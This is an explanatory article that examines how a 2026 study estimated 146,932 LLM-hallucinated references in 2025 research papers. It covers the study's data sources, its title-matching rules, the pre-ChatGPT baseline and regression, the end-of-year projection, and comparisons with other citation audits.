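# The estimate of 146,932 hallucinated citations in 2025 research papers: how it was made and how to judge it

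## What the study counted and what it reported

*LLM hallucinations in the wild*, posted on 8 May 2026, estimates that research papers from 2025 contain 146,932 references to nonexistent works made up by language models. The paper is by Zhenyue Zhao, Yihe Wang, Toby Stuart, Mathijs De Vaan, Paul Ginsparg and Yian Yin, of Cornell University, UCLA, UC Berkeley and Tsinghua University. They collected 111 million references from about 2.5 million papers, dating from 2020 to August 2025, and tried to determine which of the cited works exist. The share they could not find rose steeply from the middle of 2024 and was still rising when their data ended. They also report that made-up references are most common in fields that adopted AI quickly and in papers by small or early-career teams, that they tend to credit scholars who are already prominent, and that most of them get past moderators and journals.

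A reference is an entry in the list at the end of a research paper. It gives the authors, year, title and place of publication of a work the paper draws on. Zhao and colleagues mostly call this a "citation". Readers use the list to check a claim at its source. References are also a way of crediting researchers, because databases count how often other papers cite a work, and those counts can influence who gets an academic job.

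A large language model, such as the one behind ChatGPT, is a program that learns from vast amounts of text to produce similar text. It can write a well-formed reference to a work that doesn't exist. Researchers call plausible but false output a hallucination. Most hallucinations are hard to count because an expert has to judge each statement. References are easier to count. Russinovich, Siva Kumar and Salem (2026) chose them for their own audit, *Phantom References*, because a reference either leads to a real work by the right people or it doesn't.

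The papers come from four collections. Three hold mainly preprints, which are papers posted publicly before or without peer review. arXiv covers physics, mathematics and computer science, bioRxiv covers the life sciences, and SSRN, the Social Science Research Network, is strongest in economics and law. The fourth, PubMed Central (PMC), is the US National Library of Medicine's archive of biomedical papers. Zhao and colleagues removed the preprints from PMC so that it would represent the peer-reviewed literature, then used a random tenth of the rest. SSRN offers no public download of its papers, so the team relied on reference lists registered with Crossref, a service that stores publication records. Crossref had lists for only 421,698 of 738,379 SSRN manuscripts.

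### An estimate of an excess

The figure of 146,932 is an estimate, and nobody has a list of that many fake citations. It is often wrongly described as the number of fakes found. For example, *AI-Generated Fake Citations Undermine Scientific Research Integrity* (2026), a machine-written entry in the OECD's monitor of AI incidents, states that researchers "found over 146,000 AI-generated fake citations".

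Zhao and colleagues have a large set of unmatched references, which their search could not find in any database. Some are invented and others are real works missing from the databases, but the search result looks the same in both cases. Some references also went unmatched before OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022, at a fairly steady rate, and the team uses that rate as a baseline. They attribute the rise above it to language models and convert that rise into a number of references, using a fitted curve for the last months of 2025.

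The estimate of 146,932 is similar to an estimate of excess deaths. Epidemiologists compare the deaths in an epidemic year with those in ordinary years, and they can estimate the difference without knowing which of the dead would otherwise have lived. In the same way, 146,932 can be a good estimate of how many references language models invented, but it is not grounds for accusing a particular author, whose unmatched reference may be to a real article in a small regional journal.

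### What makes a reference nonexistent

The study counted only references whose titles belong to no real work. *The growing problem of hallucinated citations*, a feature in the journal *Nature* (Naddaf and Quill, 2026), gives an example that a language model produced during a 2025 experiment. It credits Schleider, Abel and Weisz with a nonexistent 2022 article, "Single-session interventions for mental health: Current status and future directions", supposedly published in volume 18 of the *Annual Review of Clinical Psychology*, pages 351 to 378.

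Nearly every other detail in the entry is real or believable. Schleider is a real researcher who has published on single-session interventions for teenage mental health, and both co-authors have written papers with Schleider. The title reuses words from the titles of papers they did publish. The journal is real, 18 is a believable volume number for 2022, and the page numbers are believable for that volume. The entry's DOI, the permanent code that a publisher or repository assigns to a work, begins like the DOIs of genuine papers in that journal, but it leads to nothing.

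Someone who knows the field could see no reason to doubt that entry, and may even find it more convincing than an outsider would, because the names and the topic do belong together. Joe Shockman, who runs Grounded AI, a company that sells reference-checking tools to publishers, calls these "Frankenstein" citations because they are made of pieces of real publications. Looking up the DOI or the title will expose such an entry, and Zhao and colleagues look up the title.

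That choice leaves several other kinds of faulty reference out of the count. Authors have always misspelt names and got years, journals and DOIs wrong, but a reference with these errors still passes because the search finds the work by its real title. The matching rules also allow small misspellings in the title. A reference with a real title and the wrong authors passes too, even if a language model supplied those authors. Russinovich and colleagues count a substantially wrong author list as a hallucination, as well as a nonexistent work, so their audit can flag references that the larger one passes.

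The title rule counts only nonexistent titles, so it misses the errors that language models make in references to real works. Zhao and colleagues expect such errors to be minor beside the numbers they report, but an experiment that Naddaf and Quill describe gives some reason for doubt. Linardon and colleagues had OpenAI's GPT-4o write six literature reviews on mental-health disorders and checked all 176 references. Nearly 20% were invented, and 45% of the references to real publications contained errors. That comes to about 35 invented works and some 60 real works with faulty details. Many of the errors were bad DOIs, which are less serious than false authors, and people who use a chatbot for a real paper may correct its mistakes.

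Some references could be called either nonexistent works or real works badly described. Early in 2026 Guillaume Cabanac, a computer scientist in Toulouse who studies fabricated papers, learned that the *International Dental Journal* had published an article citing him. The title in the reference resembled that of a preprint he had posted in 2021, but the reference gave the journal as *Nature*, where the work never appeared, and the DOI did not lead to the preprint. One of the dental paper's authors later traced the entry to a language model's suggestion. Under a rule based on titles, the classification of such a reference depends on how much its title differs from the original.

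The 146,932 excludes unsupported citations, which refer to real works that do not support the claims they are cited for. In his essay *Why Ghost References Still Haunt Us in 2025*, the librarian Tay (2025) distinguishes these from "ghost references", his term for citations to works that do not exist. Zhao and colleagues think unsupported citations are more common than ghost references, and unsupported citations are also harder to detect because a checker has to read the cited work and understand the claim.

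The count also leaves out references that give no title (18.2% of the dataset), as is customary in some fields, and references to news articles, reports, software and other non-scholarly material. preLights' *LLM hallucinations in the wild* (2026), a commentary for biologists on the preprint, calls the estimated citations "just the tip of the iceberg". That seems fair as a description of faulty citations of every kind, but applying it to nonexistent works alone would require evidence that the estimate is far too low.

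### Invented references before language models

People produced nonexistent references long before chatbots did. In the best-documented case, Pieter Kroonenberg, a retired Dutch professor of statistics, was reading the author guidelines of an Elsevier journal when he came across a reference to "The art of writing a scientific article" by Van der Geer, Hanraads and Lupton, dated 2000, in the *Journal of Science Communications*. He could not find the article. Elsevier's guidelines used a made-up entry to show authors how to format a reference.

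In *The mystery of the phantom reference*, Harzing and Kroonenberg (2017) found 398 papers citing the Van der Geer reference in Web of Science, a large citation database. Nearly 90% were conference papers, and most of those had appeared in *Procedia*, an Elsevier series of conference proceedings. Harzing, a professor of management, worked out the likely cause from a conference website that still offered its submission template, which ended with a sample reference list containing the Van der Geer entry. Authors typed their papers into the template and forgot to delete the entry. In a few established journals, the entry was cited in support of statements about semiconductors and cancer drug resistance, which Harzing attributed to a combination of numbered references and a possible software fault.

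Tay lists more ordinary routes to the same result. An author mistypes a title, copies a reference from someone else's list without looking at the work, or merges two similar papers into one in memory. He examined a ghost reference that had gathered 43 citations in Google Scholar and found citing papers dated 2019 and 2021, too early for ChatGPT. (He adds that those papers looked poor enough for the dates themselves to be doubtful.)

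People cited nonexistent works before November 2022, so even after real but hard-to-find works are excluded, some of the unmatched references in 2025 papers would have been there without language models. Only an increase over this earlier baseline points to something new. The Van der Geer entry would probably not add to the baseline, because Zhao and colleagues accept a title as real once at least three Google Scholar records cite it, and hundreds cite this one. The human errors that do add to the baseline are obscure ones that appear in only one or two papers.

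### The rates in August 2025

An excess rate is the rise in the unmatched share above its level before ChatGPT. Zhao and colleagues estimate the following excess rates for August 2025, the last month in the data.

| Collection | Papers | References | Excess rate, August 2025 | About one reference in |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| arXiv | about 1.4 million | 44.1 million | 0.39% | 256 |
| bioRxiv | 261,928 | 21.2 million | 0.21% | 476 |
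| SSRN | 421,698 | 26.8 million | 1.91% | 52 |
| PubMed Central (10% sample) | 374,807 | 19.2 million | 0.27% | 370 |

The rate of "one in 256" applies to references, not papers. If an arXiv paper has 40 references that the search can handle, 256 references fill between six and seven reference lists. About one paper in six or seven would then contain an invented reference if these were spread as evenly as possible. That is a ceiling on the share of affected papers, because the same number of invented references would affect fewer papers if some papers had several. The rate also does not imply that the other 255 references are sound. They may contain older kinds of error or fail to support the claims attached to them.

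SSRN has by far the highest rate, with one invented reference in every 52. At that rate, a paper with 50 references would contain about one invented work on average, though many papers could have none. The gap between the two biomedical collections is much smaller, and the rate is higher in PMC, whose papers have been through peer review, than among the preprints on bioRxiv. PMC includes a lot of clinical medicine while bioRxiv covers the life sciences, and researchers in different fields use AI differently, so this comparison doesn't show that peer review adds fakes or that it has no effect.

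All four rates are low, but the total is large because researchers publish so many papers. At PMC's rate, a million references would include about 2,700 hallucinated ones. The estimate of 146,932 covers only 2025, while the study's 111 million references go back to 2020, almost three years before ChatGPT existed. Dividing the first number by the second therefore understates the 2025 rate, giving 0.13%, which is lower than any rate in the table.

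## Deciding whether a cited work exists

Zhao and colleagues had too many references to check by hand, so they automated the search. Their program looks for each cited title in two large open databases. A language model then cleans up the references that weren't found, and the program searches the same databases again. Any still missing are looked up in Google Scholar. A reference is left unmatched only if all these searches fail.

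If the program misses a real work, the reference is counted as unmatched, but the later comparison with the years before ChatGPT will largely correct for this, as long as such misses are no more common than they used to be. If the program accepts an invented title, however, the reference is left out of the count and no later step restores it. Zhao and colleagues chose fairly lenient matching rules because they preferred an estimate that is too low to one that is too high.

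### Collecting the references

Most arXiv authors write in LaTeX, a typesetting system that can keep the reference list in a separate text file. The team took 30.8 million arXiv references from such files, covering 756,048 papers, and another 13.3 million from the PDFs of papers without LaTeX files. A program, GROBID, then split every reference into authors, title, year and other fields.

The other collections needed less of this work. bioRxiv supplies its papers in XML, which labels each part of a document, so its references were already split into fields. PubMed Central also supplies XML, and the National Library of Medicine had already split 92.4% of the references in the sample. The team ran the rest through AnyStyle, a program similar to GROBID. For SSRN, the team had only the reference lists registered with Crossref. The SSRN rate, the highest of the four, therefore covers only the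 57% of manuscripts that have a list there.

Programs that split references make a lot of mistakes. In *Benchmarking biorXiv*, GROBID's developers report testing version 0.9.0 on 2,000 bioRxiv PDFs with about 99,000 references. It recovered 83% of the cited titles exactly, and 92% when differences in punctuation, capitals and spacing were ignored. Even when some wrong letters were allowed, it failed on more than 5%. The error rate for arXiv's PDFs may differ, but anything near 5% is more than ten times the excess rate of 0.39% that Zhao and colleagues report for arXiv, so they could not treat every title they failed to find as a fake.

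To see whether the choice of file and program matters, the team took 2,201 arXiv papers that had both a LaTeX reference file and a PDF, and extracted the references in three ways. GROBID found 111,911 references in the LaTeX files and 112,353 in the PDFs. Converting the PDFs to plain text first gave 107,241. The team compared the results by Jaccard similarity, which is the number of references that two methods both find, divided by the number that at least one of them finds. Complete agreement would give 1. GROBID's two sets scored 0.935 against each other, and the plain-text set scored 0.854 and 0.857 against them. (Among the four collections and the extra material, the team needed the plain-text method only for papers that arXiv had rejected.)

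Those scores are high enough to rule out the possibility that one method missed a large part of the reference lists. They are weaker evidence that the titles are accurate, because the team treated two entries as the same if they scored at least 90 out of 100 on a measure of shared words. An entry could therefore pass with a few errors in its title.

The study dropped references without a title, roughly 20 million of the 111 million. Many physics papers, for example, list only the authors, journal, volume and page of each work they cite. A language model can invent references in this style just as easily, but a title search can't check them. The study therefore covers only part of the literature in fields where this style is customary.

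### Matching titles in two databases

The program first searches a combined copy of Semantic Scholar and OpenAlex, two free catalogues of research. Semantic Scholar alone indexes over 200 million papers, according to *Hallucination Detector* (2026), which describes another reference checker that uses this catalogue. Both catalogues are better than Google Scholar for checking whether a work exists because, as Tay explains, they don't appear to create records for works found only in other papers' reference lists.

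For each cited title, the program retrieves the 20 most similar records and compares the titles character by character. It accepts a record that meets any one of these rules:

- Under the strict rule, at most three edits turn one title into the other. An edit adds, removes or replaces one character, and the smallest number of edits needed is the Levenshtein distance.
- Under the loose rule, the longer title begins or ends with the shorter one, and the shorter one has at least 10 letters or digits.
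- Under the fuzzy rule, the indel distance between the titles, divided by their combined length, is at most 0.1.

The indel distance allows only insertions and deletions, so replacing a letter counts as two changes, according to the documentation of RapidFuzz, a software library for comparing text. If two titles are equally long, a limit of 0.1 lets about one character in ten differ.

The invented article from the previous section, "Single-session interventions for mental health: Current status and future directions", can serve as a test. Its title has 84 characters, counting spaces and punctuation. Suppose the databases hold no work with that title but do hold one of the following made-up records.

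| Record in the database | Edits (limit 3) | Does one title begin or end with the other? | Indel distance / combined length (limit 0.1) | Accepted? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Same title, but with "dental health" | 1 | No | 2/168 = 0.01 | Yes |
| Same title without the subtitle | 38 | Yes | 38/130 = 0.29 | Yes |
| Same title, but with "public health" | 6 | No | 10/168 = 0.06 | Yes |
| Same title, but with "substance use" | More than 3 | No | 18/168 = 0.11 | No |

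Any one of the first three records would lead the program to treat the invented article as real. If the databases held only the last record, the reference would go on to the next step.

Three edits are enough to cover most typing errors. The loose rule allows for missing subtitles. The fuzzy rule allows more differences in longer titles because they give authors more chances to make small mistakes. But in a long title, it allows enough difference for a whole word to change, possibly the one that names the subject.

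Such changes occur in faulty references. The Decoder's *Hallucinated references are passing peer review at top AI conferences* reports that Yuan and colleagues, who built a test set for citation checkers, include "subtle keyword swaps in titles" among their types of hallucination. A person can look at the other details before deciding. In *HalluCitation Matters*, Sakai, Kamigaito and Watanabe (2026) checked suspicious references from computational-linguistics papers by hand. When they found only a similar paper, they classified the reference as hallucinated if at least two key details, such as the title and the authors, were wrong. Zhao and colleagues' program would accept many of the same references based on the title alone.

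The loose rule could let through even more. "Future directions" has 16 letters, and the invented title ends with those words, so a record with that title, perhaps the last chapter of a handbook, would satisfy the rule. Such a match is unlikely because the program looks at only the 20 most similar records, and records that share more words with the invented title would normally fill those places. A record titled "Current status and future directions" is more likely to cause a false match, because it shares five words with the invented title.

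An invented title can also happen to match a real one exactly. Language models tend to produce titles that sound typical of a field, and a real work may already have a title as general as "Artificial intelligence in education". The program would then accept the reference, because it compares only titles.

Real works can also fail the comparison. Zhao and colleagues mention heavily mathematical papers as a weak point. One likely reason is that a formula in a title may appear as LaTeX commands in the reference but as ordinary symbols in the database, and the rules count every differing character.

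This first search matched 95.1% of the references. If that percentage refers to the 91 million or so references with titles, about 4.5 million went unmatched.

### Removing non-academic items and repairing titles

When the team looked through the unmatched references by hand, they found two common reasons for a failed search. Some references were to things a research catalogue would not contain, such as news articles. In others, the software had put the wrong words in the title field, sometimes the journal's name.

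The researchers asked GPT-4o-mini, a small, cheap model from OpenAI, whether each unmatched reference was to a scholarly work. They told it to class journal articles, conference papers, preprints and scholarly books as academic, and theses, dissertations, news and software as non-academic. The count therefore excludes invented theses. Dropping the non-academic items cut the unmatched share from 4.9% to 2.33%.

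For academic items where the team had the original text of the reference, they asked the model to read the title again from that text. The model could also mark the text as having no title or as not being a reference, as with a footnote that a program had mistaken for one. The program then searched the two databases again with the new titles, and the unmatched share fell to 1.54%.

That last drop, 0.79 percentage points, is mostly real works that the first search missed because their titles were badly extracted. It is about twice the excess rate for arXiv in August 2025. An audit that searched only once and counted every unmatched citation as a hallucination would mostly have counted news articles and software errors.

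Zhao and colleagues use a language model to sort references and copy out their titles, though they warn that audits built on such models may bring in the models' own biases. The decision about whether a work exists depends on a title search, but the model could affect the result when it copies the title. If it changed a slightly wrong title into the correct title of a real paper, the search would succeed. This would be harmless if the citing author had made a typing error, but it would hide a fake reference if a language model had produced it by altering the title of a real work.

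The sorting also has a drawback, because GPT-4o-mini sees only the wording of the reference. If it labels an invented journal article as non-academic, the data loses a fake that the study was meant to count. Losing an obscure but genuine article in the same way does little damage.

### Searching Google Scholar

The remaining 1.54%, perhaps 1.4 million references, went to Google Scholar, which has broader coverage. *Why are my citations lower in Elements than in Google Scholar?*, a Virginia Tech library help page, describes it as better than commercial databases at finding non-journal works, non-English works and works from the Global South. That comparison was with Scopus and Web of Science, not the open catalogues that Zhao and colleagues used, but those catalogues are likely to lack the same kinds of work. Google also adds new papers several times a week, so its search can find recent articles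 that a stored copy of a database lacks.

Searching Google Scholar for all 111 million references would have been impractical. In Google Scholar's *Search Help*, Google says it cannot provide bulk access to the records and asks people not to download large numbers of results using software. The team sent its searches through another company's service. They searched for the full text of the reference if they had it, then the title in quotation marks, then the title without them. Another team that repeated these searches would not get exactly the same results, because Google Scholar changes all the time and nobody can download a copy of it.

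The program accepts a reference if Google Scholar returns a record of an actual paper whose title passes the strict, loose or fuzzy rule. Google Scholar also returns many results that are not such records, including works labelled "[citation]". Its help page defines these as articles "which other scholarly articles have referred to, but which we haven't found online". Such a citation-only entry may stand for a real book from 1960 that nobody has scanned, or for an article that never existed.

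Citing an invented article can create false evidence that it exists. Suppose a 2025 paper cites the nonexistent article on single-session interventions. Google Scholar indexes the paper and its reference list, doesn't find the article, and may create a citation-only entry for it. Anyone who then searches for the title will find that entry, though its only source is the suspect paper. Even without such an entry, a search for the title in quotation marks may return the paper that cites it.

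For this reason, Zhao and colleagues accept a title known only from citations if, and only if, its entry shows at least three citing works or the exact title appears in at least three records. Sakai and colleagues handled the same problem in their manual check by classifying a reference as hallucinated if a search returned only the paper that cited it.

The threshold of three mentions is a compromise. A real conference paper from the 1980s that exists only in print and has just two later papers citing it will go unmatched. An invented title that three papers repeat will pass, as the ghost reference that Tay examined would. Because authors copy references from one another, some invented titles will eventually reach three mentions, so the same search run a few years later could accept fakes that it rejected in 2025. A higher threshold would catch more fakes but would also reject more real works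 that are hard to find.

### Works in other languages

Translated titles are hard to match at every stage. An author writing in English may translate the title of a Chinese or Portuguese article, while the database holds only the original. The two titles can have almost no letters in common, so none of the matching rules will connect them. The same problem occurs when the author keeps the original title and the database has an English one.

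Zhao and colleagues noticed such cases among the unmatched references from PubMed Central. They couldn't translate and check each one, so they left out references to any journal or other venue that appeared fewer than 10 times in the references before 2023. This removes many of the false alarms, because small regional journals are more likely to fall below that number.

The filter also removes some fakes. Kathryn Weber-Boer of the research-data company Digital Science told Naddaf and Quill that in some AI-generated references every part is made up. If a language model invents a journal along with the article, that journal's name will almost certainly not have appeared 10 times before 2023, so the filter removes the reference from the PubMed Central data. It also removes references to real journals founded since then. The estimate for PubMed Central therefore mainly covers invented articles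 attributed to established journals.

Checking by hand doesn't always settle whether a cited work exists. When *Nature*'s reporters examined the 100 most suspicious publications in a sample from 2025, they could not decide about 13 of them. Some of the 13 referred to articles said to be in regional, non-English journals.

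## From unmatched references to 146,932

Some of the references still unmatched after the Google Scholar search were invented and others cited real works, but there were too many to sort by hand. Zhao and colleagues therefore estimated the number of invented references by comparison with the years before ChatGPT.

Searches often miss real works. In *Testing Our Foundations*, Denny, Barbre and colleagues (2026) compared the references in computing-education papers with the records of the Association for Computing Machinery, the field's main professional society. They picked out 904 unmatched references that appeared to cite the field's own journals and conferences. A search of Semantic Scholar then found title matches for 665 of them. The researchers treated the other 239 only as candidates, because a search can also fail when the index has a gap or an entry is oddly formatted.

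Tools built for checking references also flag sound ones. Badalova and Mayr (2026), in *Detecting Hallucinated and Suspicious Citations*, tried five of them on 104 references they had already verified by hand. Of the 71 sound references, each tool wrongly flagged between 20 and 53.

Zhao's team searched more thoroughly than that, but if they missed just one in 250 real works, they would have flagged more real references than fake ones for arXiv in August 2025.

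### The rate before ChatGPT as the yardstick

For each month, the team divided the number of unmatched references by the number of titled references that GPT-4o-mini had classed as academic. They used the share from before ChatGPT's release as the baseline, assuming that language models produced none of the unmatched references in that period.

Suppose, using invented figures, that 0.2% of references in some collection went unmatched before ChatGPT and 0.5% go unmatched now. A million new references would then include 5,000 unmatched ones. The old rate accounts for 2,000 of them, and the method attributes the other 3,000 to language models without identifying which of the 5,000 they are.

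Researchers had already used this kind of comparison to measure AI-assisted writing. *Delving into ChatGPT usage in academic writing through excess vocabulary* (Kobak, González-Márquez and colleagues, 2024) counted words such as "delves" in 14 million PubMed abstracts. It compared each word's frequency in 2024 with the frequency expected from 2021 and 2022, and concluded that at least 10% of the 2024 abstracts had been processed with a language model. Research on excess mortality during the Covid pandemic inspired the method.

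Every estimate of this kind depends on a guess about what would have happened without language models. In *Most biomedical publications show signs of LLM-assisted writing*, Holzwarth, González-Márquez and Kobak (2026) made that guess by fitting a straight line to each word's monthly frequency from 2018 to 2022 and extending it to the end of 2025. For example, the line predicted that "these" would appear in 33% of biomedical abstracts in December 2025, but the word appeared in 50%, an excess of 17 percentage points.

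Zhao and colleagues make a simpler assumption, that the unmatched share would have stayed at its level in a single month, November 2022. This is reasonable if the share had no trend before ChatGPT. The estimate is too high if the share was already rising, because some of the later increase would have happened anyway, and too low if it was falling. The main argument for the method is therefore that the earlier rates were steady.

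That argument gets weaker with time. Holzwarth and colleagues warn that their extrapolation becomes "more tenuous" as they move away from ChatGPT's release in November 2022, and the same must hold for references. By August 2025, 33 months later, databases could have changed what they cover and authors could have changed what they cite.

### The regression

Subtracting the old unmatched share from the new one would give a wrong answer if authors had started to cite different journals. For example, searches might miss 0.1% of references to large international journals and 5% of references to small regional ones. If 1% of all references are to regional journals, the overall unmatched share is about 0.15%. If that 1% grows to 3%, the share rises to about 0.25%, even if none of the references are invented. That rise of about 0.1 percentage points is more than a third of the excess rate that the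 study reports for PubMed Central (PMC).

To prevent this, the team compare references to the same venue, meaning the journal or conference where the cited work is supposed to have appeared. They do so with a regression, a statistical method that estimates how much each of several factors contributes to an outcome:

Uᵢᵥₜ = α + Σ εₜ · 1{T = t} + γᵥ + ηᵢᵥₜ

The sum covers every month except November 2022. The symbols have these meanings:

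- Uᵢᵥₜ is 1 if reference i, to venue v in month t, is unmatched, and 0 if a search found the work.
- 1{T = t} is a month indicator, which is 1 for references from month t and 0 for all others.
- εₜ is the excess rate for month t, which the regression estimates.
- γᵥ is a venue fixed effect, a constant for each venue that allows for some venues always being harder to search than others.
- α is a constant common to all references, and ηᵢᵥₜ is whatever month and venue leave unexplained.

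Since U is 0 or 1, its average over many references is the unmatched share. For references to a given venue, the model's unmatched share is α + γᵥ in November 2022 and α + γᵥ + εₜ in month t. The difference is εₜ, so the excess rate is the change since November 2022 with the mix of venues held constant. In the example of the regional journals, the unmatched share within each kind of journal stays the same, so the regression would give an excess of zero.

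The regression also produces an ε for each month before November 2022. These values provide a simple check on the flat baseline, because they should be close to zero if it is right.

A fixed effect corrects only for constant differences between venues. If the databases stopped indexing a journal in 2024, references to its new articles would go unmatched, and the regression would count the increase in unmatched references as hallucination.

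Fixed effects can also hide real hallucinations. Suppose a language model invents a journal as well as an article, and only one paper cites that journal. If the journal's name has its own constant in the regression, that constant fits the single reference perfectly, so the reference adds nothing to ε. The estimates for arXiv, bioRxiv and SSRN may therefore miss some articles in invented journals, as the estimate for PMC does.

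In PMC, the filter that removes venues seen fewer than 10 times before 2023 has already excluded most such articles. The filter also helps the regression, because a venue with no references before 2023 has no earlier rate for comparison. The baseline for a small journal is still rough, since one unmatched reference out of ten makes a rate of 10%. But the monthly estimates combine many venues, so errors in any one of them matter less.

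### From a rate to a monthly count

To turn the excess rate into a number of references, the team multiply it by the number of references in that month:

Nₜ = Rₜ × εₜ

Here N is the estimated number of hallucinated references and R is the total number of references. The table gives the results for August 2025. The fourth column shows the R that the team must have used, calculated by dividing N by ε. The last column shows each collection's references divided by 68, the number of months from January 2020 to August 2025.

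| Collection | Excess rate ε | Hallucinated references N | Implied references R | Average references per month in the data |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| arXiv | 0.39% | 3,353 | about 860,000 | about 649,000 |
| bioRxiv | 0.21% | 478 | about 228,000 | about 312,000 |
| SSRN | 1.91% | 767 | about 40,000 | about 394,000 |
| PubMed Central | 0.27% | 8,140 | about 3.0 million | about 283,000 (10% sample) |

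The four counts add up to 12,738, and PMC supplies 64% of that total. Its excess rate is lower than arXiv's and a seventh of SSRN's, but it has far more references.

The implied 3.0 million references are about ten times what the PMC sample contains in an average month, so the team must have scaled the sample up by ten, which makes sense for a random tenth. The sample itself would have held an excess of about 814 references in August. Scaling up also multiplies any chance error in that number by ten, though such errors should be modest in a sample this large.

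Even after scaling, the PMC count does not cover all of biomedicine. The team sampled only papers in PMC's Open Access Subset whose licences allow reuse.

A small error in the reference month would have a larger effect, because it would shift every later estimate in the same direction. If the unmatched share for PMC in November 2022 happened to be 0.01 percentage points below its usual level, every later excess rate would be 0.01 points too high. With 3.0 million references a month, that would add 300 hallucinated references to each month's estimate and 3,600 to a full year's. The last few digits of 146,932 are therefore not reliable, though an error of this size would not threaten the main finding.

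The total may also count some invented references twice. When a bioRxiv preprint later appears in a journal, PMC may hold the published version, and any invented reference that remains in it is in both collections. The researchers avoid duplicates when they compare scientific fields by taking each field from only one collection, but the total adds up all four collections. The overlap between bioRxiv and PMC can't make much difference, because bioRxiv contributes less than 4% of the August count.

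### The missing SSRN references

The SSRN figures are harder to understand. A count of 767 at a rate of 1.91% implies only about 40,000 references in August 2025, roughly a tenth of the monthly average. Leaving out references without titles would explain only a little of the gap. SSRN papers with a reference list have about 64 references each, so 40,000 references would come from about 630 such papers, compared with an average of about 6,200 a month over the whole period.

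Zhao and colleagues do not explain this. Part of the reason may be missing reference lists in Crossref, where they obtained the SSRN data. Van Eck and Waltman found, in *Crossref as a source of open bibliographic metadata for preprints*, that more than half of SSRN preprints from 2023 and 2024 had no reference list in Crossref. Coverage was 57% over the study's full period, so it may have fallen, but a drop to a little under 50% would not remove nine-tenths of the references. A long delay between posting a manuscript and registering its references could, but neither source reports one.

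The gap matters because SSRN has the highest excess rate. If there had been an average number of SSRN references in August, at the same excess rate, the SSRN count would have been about 7,500, close to the count for PMC, and the August total would have been over 19,000. But this rate is based on so few manuscripts that it may not hold for the rest of SSRN. Until someone explains the missing references, the SSRN count looks too low for the whole repository, and its rate of one reference in 52 is less reliable than the rates for the other three collections.

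### Projecting the end of 2025

To cover September to December, for which they had no data, the team fitted a curve to the monthly counts of each collection and extended it:

N̂ₜ = c + a · e^(bt)

The constant c sets a fixed level, a sets the size of the growing part, and b sets how fast it grows. The letter e is the mathematical constant, about 2.718. The growth is exponential, which means the growing part increases by the same percentage every month and so adds more references each month than the month before.

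The researchers do not print how much of the 146,932 comes from the projection, but their August counts allow a rough calculation. If each of the last four months had merely repeated August's 12,738, they would have added 50,952 references, or 35% of the annual total. The projected share is probably larger, because the fitted curves rise. If the count grew by 10% a month, for example, the four months would add about 65,000 references, or 44% of the total. (The 10% is only an illustration and not a growth rate from the study.)

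So more than a third of the headline figure probably comes from months in which the team checked no references. The projection covers only four months, and the counts were still rising when the data ended. The lenient matching rules tend to make the estimate too low, but an exponential curve does not, and it would have overshot if growth slowed in the autumn. The papers from those months now exist, so repeating the search could replace the projection with an estimate from data.

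Badalova and Mayr give 0.39%, 0.21%, 1.91% and 0.27% as the rates for 2025, but these are the rates for August. The excess grew during the year, so the average rates for the year up to August were lower.

### The chance that an unmatched reference is hallucinated

The same figures can tell a reader how suspicious to be of an unmatched reference. The study calls the probability that such a reference is hallucinated p:

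p = ε / (ε + u)

Here u is the baseline, the share of references that went unmatched before ChatGPT. For this calculation, the team estimate ε by quarter instead of by month and compare each quarter with the third quarter of 2022, the last full one before ChatGPT's release. If a quarter's unmatched share is below the baseline, they set ε to zero, since a probability can't be negative.

In the invented example above, the baseline was 0.2% and the excess 0.3%, so p = 0.3 / (0.3 + 0.2), or 60%. Of the 5,000 unmatched references in a million, 3,000 would be hallucinated and 2,000 would come from the usual failed searches and human errors.

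A more thorough search increases p because it leaves fewer real works among the unmatched references, while the number of hallucinated references stays the same. If better databases had cut the baseline in the example to 0.05% and left the excess at 0.3%, p would be 86%. Repairing titles and searching Google Scholar raised p in this way. The team also compared p with a manual check of 100 unmatched references from each collection.

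Since p is an average over a whole collection, it may not fit a particular reference. An unmatched reference to a recent article in a major English-language journal is more suspicious than average, because the databases should contain that article. An unmatched reference to a conference paper from 1985 is less suspicious.

The average is still enough to describe hallucinated references as a group. Suppose 10% of unmatched references were in single-author papers before ChatGPT, and 25% are now. If p is 60%, the other 40% of today's unmatched references are the kind that existed before ChatGPT, so single-author papers should still account for 10% of those, or 4 percentage points of the 25. The remaining 21 points must come from the hallucinated 60%, so single-author papers would account for 35% of the hallucinated references (21 divided by 0.6).

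The team make this sort of calculation with a second regression, which uses p and 1 − p and adjusts for time and category of paper. It lets them compare hallucinated references with matched ones without knowing which unmatched references are hallucinated. The calculation assumes that the ordinary unmatched references still come from the same kinds of paper as in 2022. If single-author papers had begun to cite more obscure but real works, for example, the regression would wrongly attribute that change to hallucinated references.

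## Testing the estimate and its link to language models

The figure of 146,932 is right only if the unmatched share would have stayed at its November 2022 level without language models, and if language models caused the rise above that level. Zhao and colleagues offer evidence on both points, and several smaller audits in which people checked references by hand provide more.

### Would the old rate have stayed flat?

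In all four collections, the share of unmatched citations was fairly steady from 2020 until ChatGPT's release, and Zhao and colleagues date the steep rise to the middle of 2024. Those almost three years of data support a flat baseline, but the kinds of citations that failed to match could have changed while the overall rate stayed steady.

*GhostCite* (Xu, Qiu and colleagues, 2026) helps test the estimate because people checked the references its software flagged. It examined 2.2 million references in 56,381 papers from eight conferences on AI and computer security. The software flagged 2,530 references, which 16 people spent about a month checking. Just over half were valid. The team confirmed 739 as invalid. Most of these could not be traced, and the rest were real works cited with seriously wrong details. The share of papers with at least one invalid reference stayed between 0.76% and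 0.98% each year from 2020 to 2024, then rose to 1.61% in 2025.

Denny and colleagues also applied a stricter test, checking by hand 464 suspicious references from computing-education papers published since 2021. They confirmed that 30 contained fabricated details. All 30 were in papers from 2025 and 2026.

Still, software errors are one of several things that could have raised the unmatched share after 2022 even if no references were invented. In January 2026 H. Kemal İlter reported that 17.0% of the references in 50 survey papers on language models could not be traced. The corrected version, *Phantom Citations or Phantom Detectors?* (İlter, 2026), puts the share of fabricated references at 0.14%, or 13 out of 9,012. İlter's first program had extracted the references from PDFs, and it joined DOIs to the words after them and mistook fragments of tables for references. None of the 939 citations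 it labelled as "phantoms" was a fabricated reference.

Subtracting the earlier rate removes extraction errors like these from Zhao and colleagues' estimate, unless the mix of file types changed. About 30% of the arXiv references came from PDFs, and the regression adjusts for the cited venue but not for the file type. If PDFs became more common after 2022, the estimate would count some of the extra extraction errors as hallucinations. Repeating the arXiv estimate with only LaTeX files would show whether this happened.

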